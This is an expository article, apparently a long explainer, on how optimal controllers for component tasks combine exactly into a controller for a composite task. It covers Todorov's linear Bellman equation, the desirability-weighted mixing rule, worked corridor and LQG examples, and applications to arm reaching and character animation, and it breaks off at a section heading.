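# Composing optimal controllers in linearly solvable and entropy-regularized control

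## What does it mean to compose optimal controllers?

Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing actions over time so that a system does what someone wants at the lowest total cost. The system may be an arm reaching for a cup, a router that should keep delays short, or a jet engine that should burn little fuel. Reinforcement learning addresses the same kind of problem when there is no model of the system and a program must learn by trial and error. In both fields, a new task usually has to be solved from scratch, even if it closely resembles earlier ones. Composing optimal controllers avoids this by using a fixed formula to combine the controllers for several tasks already solved, the component tasks, into the controller for a new one, the composite task.

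For most control problems, nobody knows such a formula. Emanuel Todorov, a researcher in motor control, found a class of problems that has one. In *Primitives for optimal control*, he wanted to reconcile two ideas from the neuroscience of movement: that biological movements are close to optimal, and that the brain builds them from simpler primitives. The ideas were hard to reconcile because no one could explain how ready-made primitives might combine into an optimal movement.

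### Costs, policies and the Bellman equation

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state $x$ and the controller takes an action $a$. The system then incurs a cost $\ell(x,a)$ and moves at random to a next state $x'$, with probabilities that depend only on $x$ and $a$. A policy, or control law, is a rule that gives the action for every state. In a first-exit problem, the run ends when the system reaches one of a fixed set of boundary states, where it incurs a final cost $f(x)$. All other states are interior states.

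The optimal cost-to-go $v(x)$ is the lowest expected total cost from $x$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$v(x) = \min_a \{\, \ell(x,a) + E[v(x')] \,\},$$

where $E$ is the average over next states, and $v(x) = f(x)$ on the boundary. Whoever knows $v$ can act optimally by looking a single step ahead, since $v$ already accounts for everything later.

Control theorists minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards. A reward is a negative cost, so a low cost-to-go $v$ means a high value $V = -v$. The symbols $q$, $f$ and $v$ are used in formulas written in terms of costs, and $r$, $V$ and $Q$ in those written in terms of rewards.

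The minimum of two tasks' summed costs equals the sum of their separate minima only when one action is best for both tasks. For example, a robot might have to leave a corridor by one of three doors. In task A, the left, middle and right doors have costs of 0, 3 and 10. In task B, the costs are 10, 3 and 0. The optimal cost-to-go is 0 for each task, so the two add up to 0. But when the tasks are combined, the doors have costs of 10, 6 and 10, so the best achievable cost is 6, through the middle door. Neither task's stored controller uses that door, and a robot that follows each controller half the time incurs a cost of 10.

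The minimum in the Bellman equation makes the equation nonlinear. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) attribute part of the difficulty of solving optimal control problems to this nonlinearity. It also explains why composition is rare in the field. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov writes that it is unclear what one could combine, and how, to guarantee an optimal result.

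### A class of problems with a linear Bellman equation

In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov removed the minimum from the Bellman equation by changing what the controller chooses and the objective it minimizes. This class of problems is named after the paper, and the name is usually shortened to LMDP.

The first ingredient is the passive dynamics $p(x'|x)$, the probabilities of the next states when the controller does nothing. In a maze this might be a random walk. The controller then chooses the next-state probabilities $u(x'|x)$ directly, where an ordinary controller would choose a symbol such as "go left". Left alone, that freedom would make every problem trivial, so the controller pays for each departure from the passive dynamics. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

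$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \sum_{x'} u(x'|x)\,\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The total cost of a step is $q(x) + \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, where the state cost $q$ expresses how undesirable it is to be in $x$. One rule goes with it: where $p$ is zero, $u$ must be zero too. The KL divergence is then well defined, and the controller cannot jump straight to the goal or make any other move that the system could never make by itself.

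Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, illustrates the tradeoff between state cost and KL divergence with a coin. Heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the coin is fair unless the controller biases it. Leaving the coin alone has an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time has a cost of $\log 2$, about 0.69, all of it from KL divergence. The optimal controller makes heads come up with probability 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. Optimal controllers in this class are generally random, as this one is.

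The derivation, which Todorov gives in full in the supplement to the same paper, takes a few lines. Put the new cost into the Bellman equation:

$$v(x) = \min_u \{\, q(x) + \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + E_u[v(x')] \,\}.$$

Define the desirability function $z(x) = \exp(-v(x))$, which is high where the future is cheap. Since $v = -\log z$, the two terms that depend on $u$ merge into one average:

$$E_u\!\left[\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}\right].$$

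This looks like a KL divergence, except that the products $p(x'|x)\,z(x')$ do not sum to 1. Their sum is $E_p[z(x')]$, the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing by it and compensating outside the logarithm gives

$$-\log E_p[z(x')] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\!\left(u \,\Big\|\, \frac{p\,z}{E_p[z]}\right).$$

Only the second term depends on $u$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when its two arguments are equal. The optimal controller is therefore

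$$u^*(x'|x) = \frac{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}{E_p[z(x')]}.$$

It takes the passive dynamics and reweights each possible next state by its desirability. What remains of the Bellman equation is $v(x) = q(x) - \log E_p[z(x')]$, or, after exponentiating,

$$\exp(q(x))\,z(x) = E_p[z(x')],$$

with $z(x) = \exp(-f(x))$ on the boundary. The minimum has gone, and the unknown $z$ enters only to the first power. The coin makes a quick check: the desirabilities of heads and tails are 0.37 and 1, their average is 0.68, and half of 0.37 divided by 0.68 is 0.27.

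A linear equation is much easier to solve. One can start from a guess for $z$ and repeatedly substitute it into the right-hand side until it stops changing. On a model of a two-joint arm with about 20 million discrete states, this took Todorov about 30 iterations and less than two minutes. On a standard test problem, parking a car on a hill, the method matched the performance of two classical algorithms and was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration. Linearity also makes composition possible, because a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution.

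The optimal cost still contains a soft minimum, $-\log E_p[\exp(-v(x'))]$, which lies near the lowest value of $v$ among the reachable next states but also falls when several of them are good. A state with many routes to the goal therefore has a lower cost-to-go than one with a single route of the same length, because the controller incurs a control cost to keep the system from drifting off the single route.

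Most versions of the theory multiply the KL term by a temperature, written $\lambda$, $\tau$ or $\alpha$. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, the agent maximises $r - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$ at each step. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP as $\lambda$ goes to zero. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, only the control cost matters, and the best policy is to follow the passive dynamics. The derivation holds at any positive temperature with $z = \exp(-v/\lambda)$.

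The theory also has a version for continuous time and space, in which the state follows $dx = a(x)\,dt + B(x)(u\,dt + \sigma\,d\omega)$. Here $a$ is the passive drift, $u$ is an ordinary control vector such as a force, $B$ maps the control to motion, and $\omega$ is random noise. Over a short interval the KL cost becomes the quadratic energy cost $\|u\|^2/2\sigma^2$ per unit time, and $z$ solves a linear differential equation. This version is older than the discrete one. Dvijotham and Todorov credit Fleming and Mitter with bringing the exponential transformation into control theory and Hilbert Kappen with generalising it.

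In this class of problems, noise and control must be interchangeable, meaning that each can produce any outcome the other can. Todorov regards this as a more serious restriction than the KL cost, since it rules out disturbances the controller cannot produce, such as a sideways gust on a vehicle that can only accelerate and brake. Control costs also rise where noise is small, although larger state costs can partly compensate.

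### When the agent chooses actions

Few learning programs can set next-state probabilities at will. They choose actions, and the environment does the rest. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning keeps the KL price but charges it on the choice of action. In the formulation of van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, the agent in state $s$ follows a policy $\pi(a|s)$ and collects on average

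$$E_\pi[r(s,a)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a reference policy that plays the part of the passive dynamics. If $\bar\pi$ picks all actions with equal probability, the penalty equals a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy, up to a constant. Hence the other common name, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward, with the KL term included, of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Three equations define the optimum:

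$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')],$$
$$V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a \bar\pi(a|s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau),$$
$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \bar\pi(a|s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau).$$

The second line is a soft maximum over actions, the counterpart of the soft minimum above. The third is the Boltzmann policy, which favours actions with high Q-values without excluding the others. In tasks that never end, researchers multiply $V(s')$ by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 to keep the sum finite.

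Van Niekerk and colleagues use a small example to show why the optimal policy is random. An agent can go right, which ends the task, or left, which leaves it in place, and either move gives a reward of $-1$. Without the KL term, the agent should always go right. With a KL term whose reference policy picks each direction half the time, always going right has value $-1 - \tau\log 2$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and occasionally going left does better at every positive $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, the optimal policy goes left 18 per cent of the time and has value $-1.49$, compared with $-1.69$ for always going right.

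Practitioners adopted the entropy term for reasons other than composition. It encourages exploration. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that it also makes the optimal policy unique, and that this policy stays close to optimal for the original rewards because entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. A higher temperature spreads the policy over more actions. According to *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs often adjust the temperature during training to hold the entropy near a chosen target.

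The two frameworks coincide when the environment is deterministic, because choosing an action then amounts to choosing the next state. They differ when the environment is stochastic. An LMDP controller can reweight the probability of every random outcome, subject to a penalty, while an agent that chooses actions can't change the outcome probabilities that follow from each action. For this reason, Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, assume deterministic dynamics in their proof that optimal solutions compose.

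### Several things called composition

In this literature, a "solved task" is a stored function, $z$ or $Q$, from which the policy can be computed directly. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore defines a solution as the optimal Q-function. Researchers mean different things by combining such solutions.

One meaning is to reach any one of several goals. The composite task rewards an ending that suits task A or task B, and the final costs combine as $f = -\log\sum_k w_k\exp(-f_k)$ with weights $w_k$. With weights of one half, the final costs at the three doors are about 0.69, 3 and 0.69, so both outer doors remain preferable to the middle one. Rewards combine by the same rule with the signs reversed, so this is called soft-maximum composition. This is the case in which LMDP solutions combine exactly.

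Meeting several goals at once is harder. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues argue that this is also what robots mostly need, since an arm should both move to the target and avoid the obstacle, and doing only one is of little use. They average the tasks' rewards and approximate the solution by averaging the soft Q-functions. The doors example shows where the error comes from when the temperature is close to zero. Directly in front of the doors, the averaged Q-values of $-5$, $-3$ and $-5$ are correct and select the middle door. One step further back, each Q-function already assumes the agent will leave through that task's own free door, so the average is 0 even though the best attainable reward is $-3$. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats "or" and "and" as formal operations on tasks and adds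 "not".

In robotics, "blending" often refers more loosely to a weighted mixture of two trained controllers' commands. Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a mixture may fail in states where each controller succeeds alone, especially when both drive the same joints. They blend walking and kicking on a humanoid robot, but they had to train the kicking policy and the network that sets the weights, and they give no quantitative results. Their procedure does not provide a formula that yields the optimum without further learning.

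Sequential composition runs one skill after another. In the classical options framework, each skill has a set of states where it may start and a condition for stopping. One skill can follow another if the first stops in a state where the second may start. Gigliotti and colleagues point out that when an outside decision interrupts a skill midway, the robot may be in a state from which the next skill cannot succeed. A humanoid that has to jump while running can always stop first and jump from a standstill, but it then loses the momentum that would have helped it. Dvijotham and Todorov note that options divide a problem in time, while LMDP components divide it in space. They consider space the harder part because the number of states grows so quickly with the number of variables.

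The last sense is choosing among stored policies. In generalized policy improvement, the agent evaluates each stored policy on the new task and, in every state, takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Successor features let it compute those values with little computation. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy, but it may not be optimal. Van Niekerk and colleagues identify an exception for tasks that differ only in their final rewards and share a deterministic environment. As the temperature goes to zero, the soft maximum over tasks becomes an ordinary maximum and the weights no longer matter, so taking the largest stored Q-value solves the either-goal task exactly.

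## Why does a weighted sum of solutions solve the combined task?

Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) proves the exact rule for reaching any one of several goals. The proof is short because the Bellman equation for linearly solvable problems is linear.

### The theorem and its proof

Take $K$ first-exit problems from the linearly solvable class. They share the passive dynamics $p$, the state cost $q$, and the interior and boundary states. They differ only in the final cost $f_k(x)$ on the boundary. Suppose someone has already solved each of them and stored its desirability function $z_k$. A new problem has the same $p$, $q$ and states, and its final cost satisfies

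$$f(x) = -\log\sum_k w_k \exp(-f_k(x))$$

at every boundary state, for some fixed weights $w_k$. The theorem states that the new problem's desirability function is

$$z(x) = \sum_k w_k z_k(x)$$

at every state, interior states included.

On the boundary this only restates the condition on $f$, since $z = \exp(-f)$ there. In the interior, each component obeys $\exp(q(x))\,z_k(x) = E_p[z_k(x')]$. Multiply each of these equations by $w_k$ and add them up. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

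$$\exp(q(x))\sum_k w_k z_k(x) = E_p\Big[\sum_k w_k z_k(x')\Big].$$

The weighted sum therefore satisfies both the Bellman equation and the boundary condition of the composite problem.

It remains to show that no other function solves the equation with the same boundary values. Todorov writes the equation in matrix form as $z_I = M z_I + N z_B$, where $z_I$ and $z_B$ list the desirabilities of the interior and boundary states. The matrices $M$ and $N$ contain the passive probabilities of moving to interior and boundary states, with each row multiplied by $\exp(-q)$. If two functions solved the equation with the same boundary values, their difference $d$ would satisfy $d = Md = M^2d$, and so on. When state costs are non-negative and the passive system eventually reaches the boundary from every starting state, $M$ has a spectral radius below 1. Repeated multiplication by $M$ then shrinks every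 vector to zero, so $d$ must be zero.

The proof also shows why the components must have the same state cost and passive dynamics. If the state costs differed, the factor $\exp(q(x))$ would not factor out of the sum on the left. If the passive dynamics differed, the averages on the right would be over different distributions and would not combine into one.

A second proof gives more intuition. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov substitutes the linear Bellman equation into itself, step after step, until the path reaches the boundary. The result is

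$$z(x) = E\Big[\exp\Big(-\sum_t q(x_t) - f(x_{\text{end}})\Big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the interior states on the path and the average is over paths that the passive dynamics generate from $x$. All the tasks average over the same random paths and the same state costs. They differ only in the factor $\exp(-f(x_{\text{end}}))$ at the end of each path. If that factor is a weighted sum, the average is the same weighted sum. No optimisation appears in the formula, although $z$ encodes the optimal cost.

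### A corridor with two exits

A corridor with five states, 0 to 4, and exits at 0 and 4 gives a numerical example of the theorem. The state cost is zero, and without control the system steps left or right with probability one half each. Task A allows only exit 0, so its final cost is zero there and infinite at exit 4. Task B allows only exit 4.

With $q = 0$, the linear Bellman equation requires $z$ at each interior state to be the average of its two neighbours, so $z$ is a straight line. For task A it runs from 1 at exit 0 to 0 at exit 4, which gives $z_A(x) = 1 - x/4$. For task B it is $z_B(x) = x/4$. By the path formula, $z_A(x)$ is also the probability that an uncontrolled walk from $x$ leaves through exit 0, and $z_B(x)$ is the probability that it leaves through exit 4.

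With weights $w = (1, 1)$, the composite final cost is zero at both exits. The weighted sum is $z(x) = 1$ everywhere, so the cost-to-go is zero and the optimal controller does not change the passive walk. This is right because the walk always leaves through one of the exits, and neither exit is preferred.

With $w = (1, \exp(-2))$, exit 0 still has a cost of 0, but exit 4 has a cost of 2. Now $z(2) = 0.5 + 0.135 \times 0.5 = 0.568$, so the optimal cost-to-go from state 2 is $-\log 0.568 = 0.566$. Task A alone has a cost-to-go of $\log 2 = 0.693$ from the same state, all of it control cost. The composite task has a lower cost-to-go because the controller can sometimes allow exit 4, at a cost of 2, which reduces the control cost below that of always preventing it.

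### From summed desirabilities to a mixed controller

The theorem adds up desirability functions. To get the controller, substitute the sum into the optimal control law from the previous section:

$$u^*(x'|x) = \frac{p(x'|x)\sum_k w_k z_k(x')}{\sum_s w_s E_p[z_s(x')]}.$$

Multiply and divide each term of the numerator by $E_p[z_k(x')]$:

$$u^*(x'|x) = \sum_k \frac{w_k E_p[z_k(x')]}{\sum_s w_s E_p[z_s(x')]}\cdot\frac{p(x'|x)\,z_k(x')}{E_p[z_k(x')]}.$$

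The second fraction is $u_k^*(x'|x)$, the optimal controller of component $k$. The first simplifies because $E_p[z_k(x')] = \exp(q(x))\,z_k(x)$ and the factor $\exp(q(x))$ is the same for every component, so it cancels. The result is

$$u^*(\cdot|x) = \sum_k m_k(x)\,u_k^*(\cdot|x), \qquad m_k(x) = \frac{w_k z_k(x)}{\sum_s w_s z_s(x)}.$$

When all the $w_k z_k$ are positive, the mixing weights $m_k(x)$ are positive and sum to 1. The composite controller is then a state-dependent mixture of the original controllers.

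In the corridor, with $w = (1, \exp(-2))$, task A's share at state 2 is $m_A(2) = 0.5/0.568 = 0.881$. From that state, task A's controller steps left with probability 0.75 and task B's with probability 0.25. The mixture therefore steps left with probability $0.881 \times 0.75 + 0.119 \times 0.25 = 0.690$. The direct formula gives the same value, $0.5 \times z(1)/0.568 = 0.5 \times 0.784/0.568 = 0.690$. The table gives the values for all three interior states.

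| State | $z_A$ | $z_B$ | $z$ | $m_A$ | P(left), task A | P(left), task B | P(left), composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.784 | 0.957 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.568 | 0.881 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.352 | 0.711 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.807 |

The composite controller pushes left hardest at state 3, although task A has its smallest share there. A step right from state 3 ends the run at a cost of 2, while a step right from state 1 can still be undone. Task A's own controller never steps right from state 3, so even a 71 per cent share of it pushes the composite strongly left.

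The shares have to depend on the state because each component controller gives the best way to reach its own goal from the current state, however unlikely that goal has become. For example, when both exits are free, the optimal policy is to apply no control. At state 1, task B's controller always steps right, since a step left would end the run at the wrong exit. A fixed half-and-half mixture would step left from state 1 with probability only one third and, by symmetry, right from state 3 with probability one third. This mixture keeps steering the system back to the middle, at an expected total cost of 0.17 from state 2, where the optimum is zero. The correct shares at state 1 are three quarters for task A's controller and one quarter for task B's, which together leave the uncontrolled dynamics unchanged.

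Keeping the shares fixed is suboptimal even if they are correct at the starting state. When exit 4 costs 2, holding the shares at 0.881 and 0.119 in every state gives an expected cost of 0.611 from state 2, compared with the optimal 0.566. The correct $m_A(x)$ is also the probability that the composite controller finishes at exit 0.

The fixed weight $w_k$ and the state-dependent factor $z_k(x)$ do different jobs. In Todorov's interpretation, $w_k$ measures how compatible a component's goal is with the present task, and $z_k(x)$ measures progress towards that goal. With two components and equal weights,

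$$m_A(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(v_A(x) - v_B(x))},$$

so only the difference between the two costs-to-go matters. If goal A is cheaper by 5, its share is already 0.993. The composite blends its components only where their goals are about equally expensive, and elsewhere it is close to a switch.

Dvijotham and Todorov state the rule with constant weights, $u^* = \sum_k w_k u_k^*$, because of how they define a control. Their $u$ is a positive function that multiplies the passive probabilities before normalisation, so the optimal $u$ is the desirability function itself. This is consistent with the state-dependent shares, which appear when the products are normalised to sum to 1.

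The mixing rule needs the functions $z_k$ as well as the controllers. *Distributed Algorithms for Linearly-Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) points out that composition therefore does not apply to policy-search methods that return only a policy or a distribution over paths. The mixture also depends on the scale of each $z_k$. Adding a constant to $v_k$ leaves controller $k$ unchanged but multiplies $z_k$ by a factor, which changes that controller's share of the mixture.

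*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) restates the theorem for an agent that chooses actions over a fixed number of steps. The component policies mix with the same kind of state-dependent weights, provided the KL penalties on the policy and on the transitions are weighted equally. This condition matters when actions have random outcomes.

### The same rule in continuous time

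In the continuous-time version from the previous section, minimising over the force $u$ gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous counterpart of the Bellman equation:

$$0 = q + a^\top\nabla v + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(BB^\top\nabla^2 v) - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|B^\top\nabla v\|^2.$$

The last term is nonlinear. Todorov showed in *Primitives for optimal control* how the substitution $v = -\log z$ removes it. The noise term, the one with second derivatives, splits in two. One part is linear in $z$ after multiplying through, and the other cancels the nonlinear term exactly. What remains is

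$$q z = a^\top\nabla z + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(BB^\top\nabla^2 z).$$

The cancellation works only because noise and control both enter through $B$, and it would fail without noise.

Since this equation is linear, the theorem carries over. The optimal force is $u^*(x) = \sigma^2 B^\top\nabla z/z$, and inserting $z = \sum_k w_k z_k$ gives

$$u^*(x) = \sum_k \frac{w_k z_k(x)}{z(x)}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 B^\top\nabla z_k(x)}{z_k(x)} = \sum_k m_k(x)\,u_k^*(x),$$

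with the same $m_k(x)$ as before. In a continuous corridor from 0 to 4 the desirabilities are again $1 - x/4$ and $x/4$. Task A's controller pushes left with force $\sigma^2/(4-x)$ and task B's pushes right with force $\sigma^2/x$. When both exits are free, these forces have shares $1 - x/4$ and $x/4$, so each contributes $\sigma^2/4$ and they cancel at every point.

Todorov calls the agreement between the two versions surprising, because the discrete rule mixes probability distributions while the continuous rule averages forces. The difference becomes negligible over a short time step $h$, because each component's next-state distribution is a narrow Gaussian whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, while the forces shift the centres only by amounts proportional to $h$. The Gaussians therefore overlap almost completely, and their mixture is nearly a single Gaussian at the average centre.

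### Either goal, not both

The composite final cost is a soft minimum of the component costs. Write $c_k(x) = f_k(x) - \log w_k$. The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most $K$ times that term, so

$$\min_k c_k(x) - \log K \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_k c_k(x).$$

An ending with a low cost under any one component therefore has a low cost in the composite task, even if its cost under the others is high. The weight $w_k$ adds $-\log w_k$ to the cost of goal $k$, which is why a weight of $\exp(-2)$ put a cost of 2 on exit 4. Multiplying all the weights by the same number shifts every final cost equally and leaves the controller unchanged. With a temperature $\lambda$, the gap is at most $\lambda\log K$.

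The gap favors final states that have low cost under several components at once. When $K$ final costs are equal and all weights are 1, the composite cost is $\log K$ lower than each of them. This reduction is small compared with what would be needed to make the controller pursue all the goals together.

Requiring both goals would mean adding their final costs, which multiplies the exponentials on the boundary. But the product of two solutions of a linear equation is generally not a solution. In the corridor, adding the costs of tasks A and B gives both exits infinite cost, so the correct desirability is zero everywhere. The product $z_A z_B$ is zero at both exits, but it equals 0.25 at state 2, which would wrongly give that state a finite cost.

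The theorem's proof does not require positive weights. Todorov notes that the weights or even the $z_k$ may be negative, as long as the sum is positive on the boundary. For example, task B's solution in the corridor is the either-exit solution minus task A's, which gives $1 - (1 - x/4) = x/4$. This sum is zero at exit 0, the limiting case of an infinite cost. The formula for $m_k$ then gives shares of 2 and $-1$ at state 2, so the probability of stepping left is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.75 = 0.25$, the correct value for task B. The controller is still optimal but is no longer an ordinary mixture of the others. Allowing negative components also makes it possible to compute a compact set of primitives by singular value decomposition.

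Soft minima are one member of a wider family. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) defines problems indexed by a number $\alpha$ in which the final costs combine as

$$f = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log\sum_k w_k\exp((\alpha-1)f_k).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the rule above. At $\alpha = 1$, the costs-to-go themselves add, and the composite final cost is $\sum_k w_k f_k$. They add because the Bellman equation then gives the expected cost of the passive dynamics and is already linear in $v$.

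### Choosing the weights

The theorem takes the weights as given, but a user usually starts with a desired final cost and has to find weights that reproduce it. This may be possible only approximately, because $K$ components cover just a $K$-dimensional family of composite tasks.

Song, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give each component a weight that falls off as a Gaussian function of the distance between its target state and the new one. They extend both mixing rules to teams in which each agent coordinates with its neighbours, and mention a drone delivering packages to different warehouses as a use. The composite controller is optimal for the final cost that these weights imply. That cost may differ from one centred on the new target, so optimality alone doesn't guarantee that the team will reach it.

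### Mixtures of linear-quadratic controllers

The rule is especially useful when the components have formulas for solutions. The main case is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian, and all costs are quadratic. The optimal cost-to-go is then also quadratic,

$$v_k(x,t) = \tfrac12 x^\top V_k(t)\,x + \alpha_k(t),$$

and the optimal force is linear in the state, $u_k^* = -\sigma^2 B^\top V_k(t)\,x$. The matrix $V_k$ and the number $\alpha_k$ follow from ordinary differential equations that a computer integrates backwards from the final time $T$. (This $\alpha_k$ has nothing to do with the index $\alpha$ above.)

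The desirability function $\exp(-v_k)$ is a Gaussian in $x$. A weighted sum of such functions gives a closed-form solution to any problem that has the same dynamics and running cost and whose final cost is minus the logarithm of a mixture of Gaussians. Todorov argues that enough LQG components can represent any final cost to any accuracy, because mixtures of Gaussians can approximate almost any shape. The running cost must still be quadratic and the dynamics linear.

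His demonstration is a single coordinate with dynamics $dx = u\,dt + 0.2\,d\omega$, no state cost, and a final time of 10. The component final costs are $\tfrac{d_k}{2}(x - c_k)^2$, each with its own centre $c_k$ and steepness $d_k$. In this case the differential equations have a simple solution. With $s = T - t$ the time remaining,

$$z_k(x,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 d_k s}}\exp\left(-\frac{d_k\,(x - c_k)^2}{2(1 + \sigma^2 d_k s)}\right).$$

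Far from the deadline the Gaussians are wide and low, and they sharpen as time runs out.

Todorov solved three problems this way:

- One component, centred at 0 with steepness 5, gives the usual LQG result, with a quadratic cost-to-go and a linear controller.
- Three components, centred at $-1$, 0 and 1 with steepnesses 5, 0.1 and 15, give a cost-to-go with several valleys and a strongly nonlinear controller.
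- Seven components of steepness 5, spaced half a unit apart from $-1.5$ to 1.5, merge into a flat region where all states are about equally good. The controller pushes the state into this region and then does nothing, which saves energy.

The factor in front of the exponential is $\exp(-\alpha_k)$. Engineers rarely compute $\alpha_k$ for an ordinary LQG problem because it doesn't affect the controller, but the mixing weights depend on it. In the three-component problem at time zero, leaving out the factor would multiply the weight of the steepest component by $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.6, and that of the shallowest by only 1.02. In the seven-component problem, all the steepnesses are equal, so the factor cancels.

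The closed form requires a specified final *cost*. A Schrödinger bridge problem instead specifies the probability distribution of the state at both the start and the end. Its solution is the dynamics closest to the passive dynamics among those that connect the two distributions. *Lifted Schrödinger Bridges for Gaussian Mixture Endpoints* (2026) explains that when both distributions are mixtures of Gaussians, no one knows in general whether the solution is a finite mixture with closed-form components. In *Schrödinger Bridges and Density Steering Problems for Gaussian Mixtures Models in Discrete-Time*, Rapakoulias, Liu and Tsiotras (2026) mix controllers that each carry one starting component to one final component. The mixture reaches the required final distribution, but its cost is only approximately optimal.

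### An arm that chooses between two targets

Todorov also tested the rule on a nonlinear system, the previous section's model of a two-joint arm reaching in a horizontal plane. The state consists of the two joint angles, their velocities, and a fifth variable that records how long the hand has been moving slowly. The movement ends when the hand has moved slowly for long enough. Without the fifth variable, the run would end whenever the hand's speed passed through zero, including at the start. With 51 grid points for each of the first four variables and 3 for the last, the model has about 20 million states. The linear equation is still manageable because noise cannot move the arm far in one step of 0.02 seconds, so each state has only about 50 possible successors under the passive dynamics.

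The controller for a single target produced movements of different lengths and durations because the model penalises time without fixing the end of the movement in advance. The speed curves were similar at the start of short and long movements and diverged later, as they do in people.

Todorov then mixed the optimal controllers for two targets. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and it could switch targets midway if pushed off course. This behavior came from the mixing weights, without a separate program to choose the target. Because the targets were far apart and the final costs steep, the weights were close to 0 or 1 over most of the state space and changed quickly between these values where the two costs-to-go were similar. With closer targets or less steep final costs, the controller would interpolate between the targets. Todorov describes these results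 as preliminary, and the resemblance to human movement is only general.

### Linear Bellman combination in character animation

In *Linear Bellman Combination for Control of Character Animation* (2009), da Silva, Durand and Popović derived the same mixing rule for simulated human figures. Todorov credits them with developing similar ideas independently and in parallel. They wanted to reuse controllers because each one takes laborious hand-tuning or computationally intensive optimisation. Their problems have a fixed duration, so the mixing weights depend on time as well as the state.

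The rule has two uses. In *coordination*, all the weights $w_k$ equal 1, and the components either lead to different acceptable endings or lead to the same ending from different starting conditions. In *interpolation*, the goal lies between the components' goals. An "either" rule can produce something in between because each quadratic final cost becomes a Gaussian bump after exponentiation. Two equal bumps of steepness $d$ merge into a single peak if their centres are no more than $2/\sqrt{d}$ apart. If they are further apart, the sum has two peaks and the controller heads for one of them.

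To find the weights for an intermediate goal, da Silva and colleagues project the bump for the desired final cost onto the component bumps by solving a small system of linear equations. They warn that negative weights, or weights that sum to a value far from 1, indicate that the components are poorly suited to the goal.

A complex figure has too many states for a grid, so each controller's cost-to-go was approximated by a quadratic function around one optimised example trajectory. The component controllers are therefore locally optimal at best, and the theorem no longer guarantees an optimal composite. The theory also assumes smooth dynamics, so hard contact with the ground was approximated by stiff repelling forces.

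The tests compare the rule mainly with simpler ways of combining the same controllers:

- **Dives.** One controller rotated the diver too little and another too much. Linear Bellman combination produced a vertical entry into the water. Averaging the two outputs with the same weights held fixed did not.
- **Jumps.** The combined controller had to reach take-off conditions from which an existing landing controller was known to work. It did, and the figure landed. With a fixed-weight average, the figure fell.
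- **Swinging up.** A two-link gymnast, able to apply torque only at the hip, had to reach a handstand on a high bar from a starting position that neither stored controller was made for. The combined controller came closer than either controller alone or a simple blend.
- **Hills.** A walker tuned for flat ground failed to advance up a ten-degree slope. Combined with a walker tuned for slopes, it handled both, with the weights shifting as it met the hill.

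Another diving test combined three controllers made for different initial spin rates and tried the combination at eight new rates. The combination scored better than a single controller at all eight. The test did not compare it with another way of mixing the same three controllers, so some of the advantage may come from having three example dives instead of one. The fixed-weight comparisons are better evidence for the mixing rule, but most of them cover a single scene. They also don't show how close the combined controllers come to the true optimum.

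Da Silva and colleagues had to write an objective by hand for controllers that lacked one, and they had to penalise departures from an average trajectory. Without that penalty, the controllers strayed far from the example motions to meet the final goal. All the components also had to last equally long, although the researchers expected the method could be extended to first-exit problems, the case that Todorov's theorem covers.

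## When does the sum stop being exact?

The composition theorem assumes that the tasks share their passive dynamics and state costs, that they differ only in their final costs, and that the controller can reshape every source of randomness, subject to a KL penalty. The corridor from the previous section, with exits at states 0 and 4, shows what happens when tasks break the assumptions about costs and dynamics.

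### Different state costs, dynamics or discounting

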